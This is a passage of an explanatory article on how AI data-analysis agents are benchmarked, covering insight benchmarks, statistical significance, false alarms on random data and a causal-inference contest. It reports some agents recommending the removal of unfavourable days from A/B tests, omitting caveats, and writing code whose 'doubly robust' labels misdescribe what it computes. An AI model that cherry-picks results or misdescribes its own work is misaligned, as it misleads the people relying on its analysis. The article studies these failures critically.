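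Adding a finding can never lower this score. The score averages the best match for each reference insight, and a new finding can only raise a best match or leave it unchanged. Restatements and false claims are therefore not penalized. If the judge is imperfect, irrelevant findings may even raise the score, because each one is another chance of an overly generous rating. The order of the findings doesn't affect the score, because the best match is the same in any order.

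The score therefore measures coverage, not ranking, which leaves room for padding. On average, AgentPoirot could omit at least ten of its 15 findings without changing its score. Sahu and colleagues chose this design because the judge often missed better matches when they asked it to pair all the reference insights and findings at once. They also score the agent's summary against a reference summary. The judge might lower that score for padding, but no rule requires it to.

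With GPT-4o, AgentPoirot scored 0.60 for its findings and 0.44 for its summaries. When the researchers replaced each specific goal with a general request for interesting findings, the scores fell to 0.40 and 0.33. Scores for the other three models they tested fell by about as much. So a third of GPT-4o's score for findings depended on a person telling it what to look for. Agents did best on descriptive findings and worse on findings about causes, forecasts and actions.

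*DataSTORM* (2026) reports that its newer system beats AgentPoirot by 14.8% on findings and 5.9% on summaries. It correctly calls the measure "recall", meaning the share of wanted items that a search finds. *MedInsightBench* (2025) uses the same formula for medical data. In both papers, the measure still doesn't test which findings a model filters out.

### A penalty for irrelevant findings

*InsightEval* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of 50 InsightBench items and found problems with the answers as well as the score. Some goals were too vague to act on. Some questions referred to columns that didn't exist, and one reference insight stated that there was too little data on a category that was in the table. Other reference insights were duplicates. In one dataset, two of them report that most hardware incidents involve printers, so an agent that notices this gets credit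 twice.

The rebuilt benchmark has ten reference insights for each of 100 datasets. A language model drafted the material, and people checked it. The new version also measures *precision*, which reverses the comparison by scoring each of the model's findings against its best match among the reference insights, then averaging the scores. A finding that matches none of the reference insights lowers the average. Precision and recall are combined into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low whenever either of them is low.

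The courier case shows how much this fixes. Suppose the reference insights are the cost of South's extra returns and the possibility that North's gap is due to chance. Suppose also that a good statement of either insight gets a match score of 0.9, and a restatement gets at most 0.2.

| Answer | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both findings, once each | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Both findings and eight restatements | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
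| Both findings, five times each | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

InsightBench's score is the recall column, and all three answers tie on it. F1 penalizes the restatements but not the repetition. Zhu and colleagues noticed repetition in their own results, where precision was higher than recall. They explained this as agents sticking to findings they were confident about, and warned that high-scoring findings "may be correct and duplicated". F1 also ignores the order of findings, and every reference insight counts equally, whether it should stop a product launch or only describes how incidents are spread across categories.

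Precision also has a drawback, because a valuable finding that isn't in the benchmark lowers it as much as a useless one does. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a novelty score, which counts an unmatched finding if at least two of three language models judge it correct. This protects original findings, but it may also let some padding back in, because a correct finding can still be trivial.

AgentPoirot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with a recall of 0.55, a precision of 0.63 and an F1 of 0.59. The same agent reached 0.54 with GPT-4o, while GPT-4o without an agent's repeated questions got 0.34. Both models are now old. Zhu and colleagues argue that F1 is the better measure because it came closer than recall to the scores that human experts gave. This is weak support because F1 was higher than recall for every agent and the experts' scores were evidently higher still, so any measure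 that gave slightly higher scores would also have come closer.

### Deciding what to investigate

Both benchmarks give the agent a goal. In *Hunt Instead of Wait*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested models without one. They distinguish *executional intelligence*, the ability to carry out a given task, from *investigatory intelligence*, the ability to decide what is worth investigating. Their benchmark, DDR-Bench, gives a model a database, tools for querying it and an instruction such as "Start analysing the user with userid=2048." The model decides what to look at and when to stop.

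The material covers 100 hospital patients, 91 people who wore activity trackers, and 100 companies' annual accounts. The researchers took the answers from information they had kept from the model. For patients, this was the doctors' notes, from which a language model extracted facts that the test results and prescriptions should also reveal. Over fifty experts helped screen the resulting 2,058 checklist items. The score is the percentage of items that the model's findings support, according to an LLM judge.

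Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 47.7%. The open model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 38.8%, GPT-5.2 37.1% and Gemini 3 Flash 30.7%. Models have improved a lot since then, so these figures don't show the limit of what a model can do at the end of 2026.

To measure how much of the difficulty lay in choosing what to investigate, Liu and colleagues also turned each checklist item into a direct question and put these questions to one open model, Qwen3-Next. It averaged 43.2% on the questions, compared with 32.6% for the notes it made while exploring freely and 28.3% for its final reports. On company accounts, it scored 70.6% on the questions, compared with 45.6% for notes and 31.1% for reports. So the model could often do analyses that it had not done unprompted. But a direct question can also give away part of the answer. On the activity data, the questions slightly lowered the model's score compared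 with exploring freely.

The researchers then examined 206 missed items by hand. In 58% of them, the model had not explored enough. It either never opened the relevant tables or found the right data but didn't investigate further. In other cases, models had the data but stopped at descriptive statistics or mistook a falling trend for a rising one. Stronger models were more likely to over-reason, drawing conclusions the data did not support. The best-performing models tended to explore widely at first and make most of their gains late, from a few precise queries that tested a particular idea.

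On company accounts, Claude Sonnet 4.5's notes supported 78% of the checklist items, but its final report supported only 61%. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 60% to 38%, while GPT-5.1 rose from 37% to 44%. The checklist score falls whether a model loses facts by mistake, as GPT-4o seems to have done in the Getinge summaries, or sensibly omits facts the reader doesn't need.

As with InsightBench, extra findings don't lower a model's score on most of this benchmark. Liu and colleagues also found that the judge was sometimes too strict. The models had instructions to describe what was going on rather than list individual figures, but the judge sometimes gave no credit because the figures were missing. In those cases, a model would have scored higher by ignoring its instructions and listing the figures.

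To check whether the checklist was too narrow, a language model compared the usefulness of findings that matched nothing on it. Models with high checklist scores also tended to produce the more useful unlisted findings. This makes it less likely that the checklist unfairly favors particular models, although usefulness was again judged by a language model rather than measured by the findings' effect on anyone's decision.

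### Findings from expert reports

The reference insights in Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues' *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026) come closer to what a professional chose to tell a reader. Their benchmark, DataGovBench, uses public data from government websites. For its Table Insight task, they extracted 56 findings from reports that experts had already written about six datasets. Models received the data without a question and had to produce findings and a summary, which GPT-4o scored by InsightBench's method.

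DataGovBench also has a task in which models answer specific questions about tables, so it is possible to compare progress on the two.

| Model | Individual questions answered correctly | Findings | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 0.319 | 0.399 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0.315 | 0.405 |
| GPT-5.1 | 49% | 0.311 | 0.401 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 0.323 | 0.453 |

These results are for the researchers' own agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher on findings with AgentPoirot, at 0.338, the highest score of all. The model, which dates from February 2026, is also the newest with a published score on any of these four benchmarks.

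GPT-5.1 answered many more questions correctly than GPT-4o, which is a year and a half older, but its findings were no closer to the experts'. Models may have improved more slowly at choosing what to report than at answering questions. Other explanations are possible, since six reports are a small sample and the models weren't told who the reports were for. All the models also worked through the same agent, which may have limited the stronger ones.

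Hasegawa and colleagues then had GPT-4o grade 280 pairs of findings in more detail. The agents usually found the right topic, but they did worse at making the expert's main point and at naming the same places or groups. For example, an agent might correctly report that a rate varies by region when the expert's point was that one region had fallen behind. Although the agents reported plenty of figures, none of their findings scored even 3 out of 5 for giving the same figures as the expert.

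The main results of these four benchmarks include no score for a human analyst, so 0.34 can't be read as a third of an expert's ability. Experts who summarize the same data often pick different things, as Gkatzia pointed out, so a second expert who had never seen the official report might also score well below 1.

*EurekaBench* (2026) gives further evidence, this time from science, that accuracy and insight are separate abilities. Its researchers ranked AI agents by how accurately their proposed explanations predicted data and by how much scientific insight the explanations offered, as judged by two newer language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The two rankings were only weakly correlated (0.20), and in about 40% of the comparisons without a tie, the more accurate agent offered less insight.

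### Padding and order

Of the four benchmarks, only InsightEval explicitly penalizes padding, and none scores the order of the findings. An agent that lists the decisive finding 14th of 15 gets the same score for its findings as one that lists it first, even though a busy reader may never read that far.

Some tests in narrower fields do penalize irrelevant answers. *Computational KJ-Ho* (2026) uses precision and recall to compare a system's findings from customer interviews with those that experienced marketing researchers had agreed on. *LEGION* (2026) has agents search simulated records for signs of a cyberattack and also measures both precision and recall. The agents clearly beat fixed, rule-based procedures, and tripling the amount of harmless but suspicious-looking activity did not significantly change the results. Agents can therefore be good at ignoring distractions when they know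 what they are looking for, but a business analyst often has to work out what to look for first.

Developers are also starting to train models not to pad their analyses. *Towards Autonomous Business Intelligence via Data-to-Insight Discovery Agent* (2026) describes a training reward that rejects findings that repeat earlier ones or don't focus on the key factors.

Ranking is harder to test because someone has to know the right order. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) has an LLM judge rank findings about a chart from best to worst, but gives it only the sentences, without the chart or any description of it. That is enough to rank a clear, careful sentence above a vague one, but not to tell which of two clear sentences would change a decision. *Seeing Is Not Deciding* (2026) comes closer to testing this by including "evidence prioritization" among five tasks that a chief executive might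 face, across 50 business scenarios.

An agent that selects findings well on average may still select poorly in the one run a user relies on. *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (2026) found that agents got widely varying results when they repeated the same business analysis, even though the task allowed for nearly perfect answers.

A more direct test is what people achieve after reading the findings. *Insights Generator* (2026) compared reports from two AI systems that diagnose why other AI agents fail. Twelve experts rated individual findings without knowing which system had produced them, and the two systems scored almost the same, 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5. The experts agreed so little that their ratings couldn't have shown which system's findings were better. But when practitioners used the reports to fix an agent, its performance improved by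 30.4 percentage points with one system's reports and 16.2 with the other's.

This is close to measuring the value of information directly, because it compares what readers could do with each report. The experts' ratings didn't show the difference, even though one of the criteria was how actionable each finding was. Part of the reason may be that the experts judged findings one at a time, while the practitioners worked from whole reports. An equivalent test for the courier shop would give different reports to the managers of many similar shops and compare their return costs a few months later. That would be slow and expensive, which helps explain why most benchmarks compare findings with a list instead.

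## Telling a real difference from noise

A finding that would change a decision may still be noise. The shop's owner could drop North's courier over a 10% return rate that would have fallen back to 8% the next month anyway. Analysts can estimate this risk from the figures already in the table.

### Standard error and small samples

The *standard error* of a figure is how far chance typically moves it from its underlying value. For a rate *p* measured on *n* orders, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). North's 10% on 400 orders has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, while South's 8% on 6,000 orders has a standard error of 0.35 points.

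To test the gap between them, an analyst assumes that both regions share the overall rate of 8.1% and asks how large a gap chance would then produce:

> Standard error of the gap = √(0.081 × 0.919 × (1/400 + 1/6,000)) = 1.4 percentage points

The observed gap of 2 points is about 1.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 16% of the time, the "one month in six" of the courier example. This 16% is the *p-value*. It is not the probability that the gap is noise, which also depends on how likely a real difference was beforehand. By convention, analysts call a difference *statistically significant* if its p-value is below 5%, which requires a gap of about two standard errors.

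Quadrupling the number of orders halves a rate's standard error. If North had the same 10% rate on 1,600 orders, the gap would be 2.6 standard errors, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

Small groups therefore tend to fill both ends of a ranking. Suppose the shop also delivers to 20 villages, each with 50 orders and an underlying return rate of 8%. The highest rate among them would typically be about 16% and the lowest about 2%. If a model singled out these two villages, its figures would be correct, but the difference between them would be due to chance.

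A significant difference may not be important. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) points out that a tiny difference can be significant in a large sample, and recommends also reporting a *confidence interval*, a range that shows the possible size of an effect and the uncertainty about it. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true value. For the two couriers, the interval puts North's rate between 1 point below South's and 5 points above it. The shop can't rule out a serious problem in the North, but it doesn't have good evidence of one.

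### Many comparisons

The 5% threshold limits false alarms for a single test. If an analyst tests 20 independent segments and none has a real effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A data agent can easily make 20 comparisons by splitting sales by region, product and weekday. If it reports only the most striking one, the reader can't tell that it made 19 others.

The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a 5% threshold becomes 0.25% per test, and the chance of any false alarm falls to just under 5%. But each difference then has to reach about three standard errors instead of two, so the analyst will miss more real effects. Holm's method recovers some of them. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% ÷ 20, the next smallest with 5% ÷ 19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

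Another option is to test on fresh data. An analyst who notices a bad village in March can test only that village on April's data, and the ordinary 5% threshold applies again.

### The most popular hotel room

In 2023, Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 and two analysts five open questions, including which room in a hotel was the most popular. All three named the same room, which had 69 reservations. The runner-up had 66, and the room with the fewest had 51.

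GPT-4 wrote that the top room "may have the most appealing features or activities for guests" and that the bottom room might be less attractive. It also inferred that the bottom three rooms varied more in appeal than the top three, although the bottom three differed by only 5 reservations and the top three by 6. The senior analyst pointed out that the top room led by just 3 reservations, said that the gaps between rooms weren't large, and suggested the number of guests as another measure of popularity.

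The calculation supports the senior analyst. If bookings arrive independently, each room's count follows a *Poisson distribution*, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. The standard error of the difference between 69 and 66 is √(69 + 66), or 11.6, so the lead of 3 is about 0.26 standard errors.

Chance could also explain the full range from 51 to 69. Suppose the hotel has ten equally popular rooms that average 60 reservations each. Each count would typically vary by √60, or about 7.7, and the expected gap between the highest and lowest counts would be about 3.1 times that, or 24. The observed gap was 18. Even with only the six rooms that GPT-4 named, chance would produce a gap of about 20. The counts therefore give no reason to think that any room was more popular than the others, so there may be no difference in popularity for the rooms' features to explain.

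This calculation is approximate, because nobody can book a room that is already taken. In a busy hotel, the counts would vary less than a Poisson distribution implies, so a gap of 18 could be stronger evidence of a real difference. The senior analyst didn't do a test either, and seems to have judged the gaps by eye.

Cheng and colleagues nevertheless ranked GPT-4's answer first because more of its bullet points offered insights. Most of those insights were explanations for differences that chance could easily have produced. Ranking the senior first on this question would have widened the senior's overall lead from 13–12 to 14–11.

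### Tests on data without a pattern

Researchers can test how models handle noise by giving them data with no pattern and counting the patterns they report. In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) asked five models to explain the regularity in short series of random numbers, such as 54, 1, 78, 7, 49. Saying that the series was random counted as a success. OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 52 of 100 series, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 31 and GPT-4.1 on 8. On the rest, the models gave rules that didn't fit the numbers. But the question implied that there was a regularity, so the test partly measured whether a model would contradict the person asking. The models also date from early 2025.

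For a more realistic test, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, used 11 datasets from published research, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether instructors' looks affect their student ratings. They shuffled every column separately, which keeps the values but destroys any relationship between columns. An agent running on GPT-5.2-Codex then analyzed each shuffled dataset 100 times and answered on a scale from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes).

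The agent's average answer on shuffled data was between 7 and 32 for every dataset, so it usually recognized that there was nothing to find. In some runs, though, it gave a strong yes. Rewolinski and colleagues found that this happened because the agent misunderstood statistical significance, or because it tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value, which is the multiple-comparisons mistake. It made this second mistake even though it had been instructed to take significance into account.

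The researchers also ran the agent on the original data and concluded that a yes was poorly supported for 6 of the 11 datasets. For five of those six, the agent's average answer was no, so the main risk is that a user runs it only once and happens to get a yes, which was possible on every dataset.

People also reach different conclusions from the same data. Twenty-nine groups of human analysts had already studied one of the 11 questions, whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Of the human reports, 76% supported a yes answer, compared with 86% of the agent's runs, and the human conclusions varied more.

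The most informative test of recent models is Liu's (2026) *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*. Each agent received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors. It had to build a forecasting model and say whether the model would beat a forecast based on the historical average. In 110 of the samples, no predictor was related to the returns.

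In 34% of those samples, Claude Opus 5.5 nevertheless said that its model would win. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 16%, GPT-6.1 Terra in 44%, and Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, in 35%. A conventional test with Holm's correction gave a false alarm in 8% of the samples. In the main group of 80 samples without a signal, 51% contained at least one predictor that would have passed an ordinary 5% test by chance. The agents were therefore more cautious than someone who accepts any predictor that passes such a test, but less cautious than someone who corrects for the number of tests.

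Liu's instructions hadn't set a threshold, and a looser threshold also catches more real effects. When one predictor did explain 1% of the variation in returns, Terra reported success in 84% of samples, while the conventional test detected the predictor in 56%. Liu then loosened the test to match each agent's false-alarm rate. None of the three commercial agents did clearly better or worse than the loosened test. Their main weakness seems to have been that they required too little evidence.

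Liu then added one sentence to the instructions, telling the agents to predict success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, after accounting for everything they had tried. Liu also reran Sol and Terra without the sentence for comparison, so their starting figures differ slightly from those above.

| Agent | False alarms without the rule | False alarms with it | Real signals detected without the rule | Real signals detected with it |
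|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

The sentence almost eliminated false alarms, but Sol and Terra then missed most of the real signals. They were stricter than necessary, since a conventional test with a 1% false-alarm rate would detect about 25% of them. Opus did about as well as a conventional test with a similar false-alarm rate. Whether the sentence helps a business depends on which mistake costs more. A shop that can cheaply check a suspected problem may prefer a few false alarms to missing a bad courier.

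A sentence about earlier research also changed the answers. Sol predicted success in 59% of a separate set of samples when told that prior research pointed to a real signal, but in only 19% of the same samples when told that success was very unlikely. Some shift is reasonable, because earlier evidence should count. But a manager who mentions a hunch could get a very different report from the same data than one who doesn't.

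No study appears to have counted how often current models run a significance test when nobody mentions one. Liu's first experiment comes closest, and suggests that the agents don't reliably apply the usual standard. *Fisher-R1* (2026) reports that agents can make subtle errors even when their whole task is a well-defined hypothesis test.

### Searching until something turns up

An agent can also create false alarms by revising its analysis after seeing the result. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on experiments in which the treatment had no effect. Analysts often adjust experimental results for what they already knew about each person, such as past purchases, and can reasonably do so in many ways. Eleven models each had ten rounds to refine the adjustment and saw the estimated effect and p-value in every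 round.

The models reported a significant effect in 11.1% of the experiments, when 5% would be expected. Part of this excess did not come from searching, because the models' first analyses, which they chose before seeing any results, gave false alarms in 7.5% of the experiments.

He and colleagues reduced the false-alarm rate to 6.8% by releasing the data in batches. The model had to fix its analysis of each batch before seeing that batch's results, and could use what it learned only on later batches. When the researchers reran these analyses on the complete data and reported the most significant one, the rate rose again to between 8.8% and 12.1%, depending on the model. The protection came from fixing each analysis before seeing its results, rather than from the analyses themselves.

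Users sometimes ask for this kind of search. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Meta's staff use to analyze A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups. One user asked, "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?" If a change had no effect, checking each week of a four-week test separately would give a 19% chance of a false alarm. Checking all 22 overlapping seven-day periods would raise that chance.

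In some sessions, the agent itself recommended removing days with unfavorable results, though Daley and colleagues don't say how often. They point out that an analyst's limited time used to restrict such searches, whereas an agent can make another comparison in seconds. Meta now audits finished sessions for these requests and suggestions. Under its rule, people may look anywhere when debugging, but should base a launch decision on the measures and duration they chose before the test began.

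The same speed is valuable for finding faults in the data. The agent took ten minutes to discover that a metric was counting some activity twice, a problem that would otherwise have stayed open for a day. But Meta wrote routine checks into the agent's instructions instead of leaving them to the model's judgment. The standing instructions require a data-integrity check every time the agent retrieves results, and 17 of its 97 sets of task instructions concern statistical validity.

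### When the same analysis gives different answers

Chance also affects a language model's analysis, because two runs on the same data can proceed differently. *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* measured this with a simulated supply chain. Some suppliers delivered faulty goods to a wholesaler, which passed them on to stores and customers. No column in the data marked the faults, so the agents had to trace them from later changes in customer demand, store orders and sales, then list the combinations of supplier and product responsible.

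The score was the number of combinations on both the agent's list and the correct list, divided by the number on either list. For example, if four combinations were faulty and an agent named three of them and one that wasn't faulty, it scored 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6.

The researchers tested 15 configurations, mostly the same models at low and high reasoning effort, and ran each five times under four conditions. The average score was 0.36. Adding summary tables or making the request clearer hardly changed the score, but a weaker signal in the data reduced it from 0.41 to 0.23.

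They also combined each configuration's average with its *coefficient of variation* (CV), the standard deviation of the scores divided by their average:

> Business utility = average score × *e*^(−2.25 × CV^0.88)

The selected results below are averages over the four conditions.

| Model and reasoning effort | Average score | CV | Business utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
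| GPT-5.2, extra high | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro overtakes GPT-5.2 on business utility because its scores were steadier. The exact order depends on the formula, whose constants come from research on how strongly people react to losing money, so they may not suit every company. Five runs per condition also give only a rough estimate of variation, and the benchmark includes no human analysts for comparison. Still, GPT-5.4's results show that a model could do this task well and fairly consistently by May 2026, and newer models may do better.

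The variation matters to business users because they normally see only one run. They can't tell from a confident report whether the run was good or bad, so they may end a contract with a blameless supplier and keep the one at fault. Checking the answer means redoing much of the analysis, which uses up the time the agent was supposed to save.

Repeating the analysis can expose this problem. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) ran each question 100 times and found that GPT-4o got some of the harder ones right only about half the time. In Liu's experiment with newer models, two runs on the same sample disagreed 12% of the time for Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. But agreement between runs doesn't prove that a result is right, because every run uses the same noisy data and can make the same mistake about the noise.

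### Warnings in finished reports

A reader who sees only the finished report depends on it for warnings about weak data. *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws a chart to check each important statistic, then keeps, qualifies or reconsiders its interpretation. GPT-5.1 scored the system's reports for 87 datasets on a scale of 1 to 5. It gave the top score to 87.4% of the reports for factual accuracy and agreement between the text and the charts, but to only 52.9% for caveats about data problems such as missing values, extreme observations and small samples.

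These scores are only a rough guide, because GPT-5.1 graded each report just once and was also part of the system. The gap is still notable because the system was designed to catch misleading statistics. A report can describe its figures and charts correctly without mentioning that a small group or an unusual value makes them unreliable.

In one of its better reports, the system found a correlation of −0.34 between horsepower and sales in data on passenger cars, which suggests that more powerful cars sell less. The chart showed that one car, the Dodge Viper, had low sales and far more horsepower than most of the others, so the system usefully warned that the correlation might depend on it. However, the system couldn't recalculate the correlation without the Viper, a quick check that would have shown whether the warning mattered.

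A model can also leave out the sample size. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026) gives the example of a model-written report on bias in criminal sentencing. The report correctly explained that its odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome in two groups, wasn't significant because the confidence interval included 1, the value for no difference, and it noted that the estimate was imprecise. But it didn't state how many cases it had used or whether there were enough for a reliable analysis, so a lawyer couldn't tell whether the data showed little sign of bias or there were too few cases to detect it.

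## Choosing a method and defending it

A report can state its sample size, list every caveat and still use the wrong measure. Suppose the shop wants to know which courier is faster. North's median delivery time is two days, but a few parcels spend weeks in a depot, which raises its average to four. South's median and average are both three days. North is therefore faster by the median but slower by the average, and the shop can't tell from the delivery records alone which measure it should use.

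When an analyst gives a reason for using a method, the reader can see that there was a choice. If the analyst writes "I compared medians because a few stray parcels distort the average", the owner can object that customers complain about those parcels, and ask how many arrive more than a week late. If the report only states that North is faster, she has no reason to ask. Readers could argue with the senior analyst's choice of candidate in 2023 because the analyst had explained that it was based on support minus opposition.

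An analyst can give a reason for a bad method, or use a good one without explaining why. The stated reason may also not match the calculation. A report might describe medians when its code computed averages, or its code might leave out parcels that never arrived. Readers usually see only the written reason, so anyone assessing a model has to check its code and answers too.

### The 2016 causal-inference contest

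Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) checked both in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* by entering ChatGPT Codex 5.2, an OpenAI model specialized for programming, in a statisticians' contest that had ended ten years earlier.

The contest was about estimating the effect of a treatment that nobody had assigned at random. For example, if customers with a loyalty card spend more than others, the card may have led them to spend more, or people who already spent the most may have signed up for it. A background factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome is a *confounder*, and an analyst has to adjust for it.

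Dorie, Hill and colleagues (2017) describe their competition in *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference*. They took 58 background variables from a real study of pregnancies, then simulated the treatment and the outcome in many ways to create 7,700 datasets, so they knew the true effect in each one. They also guaranteed that the 58 variables included every confounder. Each entry was a program that its authors wrote without seeing the datasets. For each of the 7,700 datasets, the program had to estimate the average effect on those who received the treatment and give a 95% confidence interval.

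Perrett and colleagues gave Codex the same instructions 20 times and ran each of the resulting scripts on all the datasets. They compared the scripts with nine entries from teams of PhD-level statisticians, six simple or outdated methods, and nine methods that the organizers had built after the contest by combining features of the best entries. They used these measures:

> Bias = average of (estimate − true effect)
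>
> RMSE = √[average of (estimate − true effect)²]
>
> Coverage = number of intervals that contain the true effect ÷ number of intervals

RMSE stands for root mean squared error. To make the datasets comparable, the researchers divided each error by the standard deviation of that dataset's outcome. If a program guesses 0.3 too high on one dataset and 0.3 too low on another, its bias is 0 but its RMSE is 0.3. Coverage should be 95%. A program could achieve that with very wide intervals, so the researchers also compared the intervals' average length.

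Most methods in the original contest had an RMSE of about 0.05 or less. The true effect was typically about 0.7, so a program that always answered zero would have had an RMSE of roughly 0.7.

### What the twenty scripts did

Codex used only two approaches. One was a *causal forest*, which averages many decision trees. Each tree sorts people into similar groups and compares treated with untreated people within each group. The other was weighting, which estimates each person's probability *p* of receiving the treatment and gives each untreated person a weight of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), so that those who most resemble the treated group count the most. In many of the weighting scripts, Codex also tried to make the estimate *doubly robust* by adding a model of the outcome, so that the estimate would still be right if only one of the two models was.

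| Approach | Scripts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Causal forest, using an existing package | 8 | Errors similar to those of mid-ranking experts |
| Weighting, written from scratch | 4 | Ran, but did worse than most experts |
| Weighting, written from scratch | 5 | Extreme errors, with an RMSE from 3 to 219 billion |
| Weighting, written from scratch | 3 | Failed to run |

(The paper counts eleven weighting scripts, but its appendix prints twelve.)

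No script matched the best experts. The eight causal forests came closest, but their intervals were longer than most experts' intervals and contained the true effect less often. None of the scripts used Bayesian Additive Regression Trees (BART), which Dorie and colleagues had named among the top performers and which has done well in similar contests since.

Five scripts did worse than always answering zero, and two of them had an RMSE above 100 billion standard deviations. The weights probably explain the two largest errors. An untreated person with a *p* of 0.5 gets a weight of 1, but one with a *p* of 0.99 gets 99, and one with a *p* of 0.999999 gets about a million. A badly fitted model can push *p* even closer to 1, and then a single person's data determines the answer. Of the four weighting scripts that avoided extreme errors, three capped *p* at 0.99 and the fourth rescaled its weights,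 but the two worst scripts did neither.

However, RMSE can make a rare failure look like a constant one because it squares each error. A script could reach an RMSE of 219 billion with an error of 19 trillion on one dataset and perfect answers on the other 7,699. Perrett and colleagues don't report how many datasets each script got badly wrong, which would matter most to someone with a single dataset. The averages do give a good idea of that number for one of the five, Script 14. Its RMSE of 3.07 and bias of −2.8 could be that close in size only if it made large errors in the same direction on most of the datasets.

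Script 14 also shows how a label can fail to match a calculation. A comment in its code reads "Doubly-robust ATT estimator", where ATT is the average effect on the treated. The next line should add up the differences between actual and predicted outcomes for the treated people only, but a misplaced comma makes it add up everyone's differences, plus the number of treated people. Script 19 has a similar label, but it subtracts a list of figures for untreated people from a list of a different length for treated people. The programming language R repeats the shorter list and gives only a warning, so the script compared unrelated people and still produced an estimate. Anyone who read only the comments would have thought that both scripts used a respected method.

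Statisticians make this kind of mistake too. Perrett and colleagues print a correction beside the two worst scripts, and it also combines lists of different lengths. That may be a slip in preparing the appendix, but it supports their advice to be careful about writing such methods from scratch. All eight scripts that used a package written by specialists gave reasonable estimates.

### Was the contest fair to Codex?

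The three scripts that failed to run all crashed because a category was missing from part of the data, for example when a rare category dropped out as the script resampled the records. Testing them on similar data would probably have exposed this. Perrett and colleagues don't say whether Codex could run its code before submitting it. The statisticians couldn't see the contest data either, but they had up to a few weeks and could have tested their programs on made-up data in the same format. A person using Codex at work would normally paste the error message back and get a corrected script.

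The organizers were also more forgiving in 2016, restarting one expert entry, h2o, many times because it often failed to run. Its intervals averaged about 6 standard deviations in length, too long to be useful when the typical effect is 0.7. BART's intervals contained the true effect about 82% of the time, and Dorie and colleagues called the intervals from all the original entries somewhat disappointing.

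The human entries' RMSE had a standard deviation of 0.029, compared with tens of billions for Codex. This difference in consistency is harder to interpret, because each expert entry was one team's considered choice of a method it knew well, while the Codex scripts were 20 unfiltered attempts. A team that tried 20 versions and submitted the best would have looked more consistent than it was. Perrett and colleagues answer that getting better results from Codex would take a person with statistical expertise, who would then deserve part of the credit. That is a good reply to the suggestion of better prompts, but not to the suggestion of letting the model test its own code, which needs no expert.

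Two of the researchers, Hill and Scott, had helped run the original contest. The team tested only one model, and OpenAI has released several newer ones since. The study is strong evidence that in early 2026 a leading model's code for an advanced method could run without error messages and still be badly wrong, but it is much weaker evidence of how far current models that can test their work fall short of statisticians.

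### Reasons in a contest that scored answers

Contest entrants didn't have to give reasons for their choices. Dorie, Hill and colleagues (2019) note in *Rejoinder*, their reply to comments on the original paper, that entrants hadn't told the organizers what decisions they made, including how they prepared the data. One of the strongest teams combined a library of methods but left out BART. In its later comment on the contest, the team explained why one might not want to rely on BART alone, but not why it left BART out of the library. The organizers suggested that future entrants keep a log of their choices and share it afterwards. Experts can therefore use a sound method without defending it, and a lack of stated reasons in a model's analysis isn't by itself a sign of poor work.

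Dorie and colleagues tried to predict each method's error from features of the data that an analyst could measure. For most methods, those features explained less than 10% of the variation in error, so an entrant who justified a method by how the data looked would have given a reason with little predictive value. It did matter whether a method modeled the outcome flexibly, without assuming straight-line relationships. According to the contest instructions, the datasets would vary in how nonlinear they were, yet most of the weighting scripts used linear models. A comment in one causal-forest script came close to the right reason by describing the method as "flexible nonparametric".

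### What agents compute and what they report

Newer studies suggest that knowing the right method and carrying it out are still separate abilities. *CausalDS* (2026) compares the two directly. Some of its tasks can be solved from a description of what causes what, such as working out which variables an analyst should not adjust for, while others require the data. On the harder of its two exams, GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude Opus 4.8 had pass rates near the top on tasks that needed only the description, but among the lowest on tasks that needed the data.

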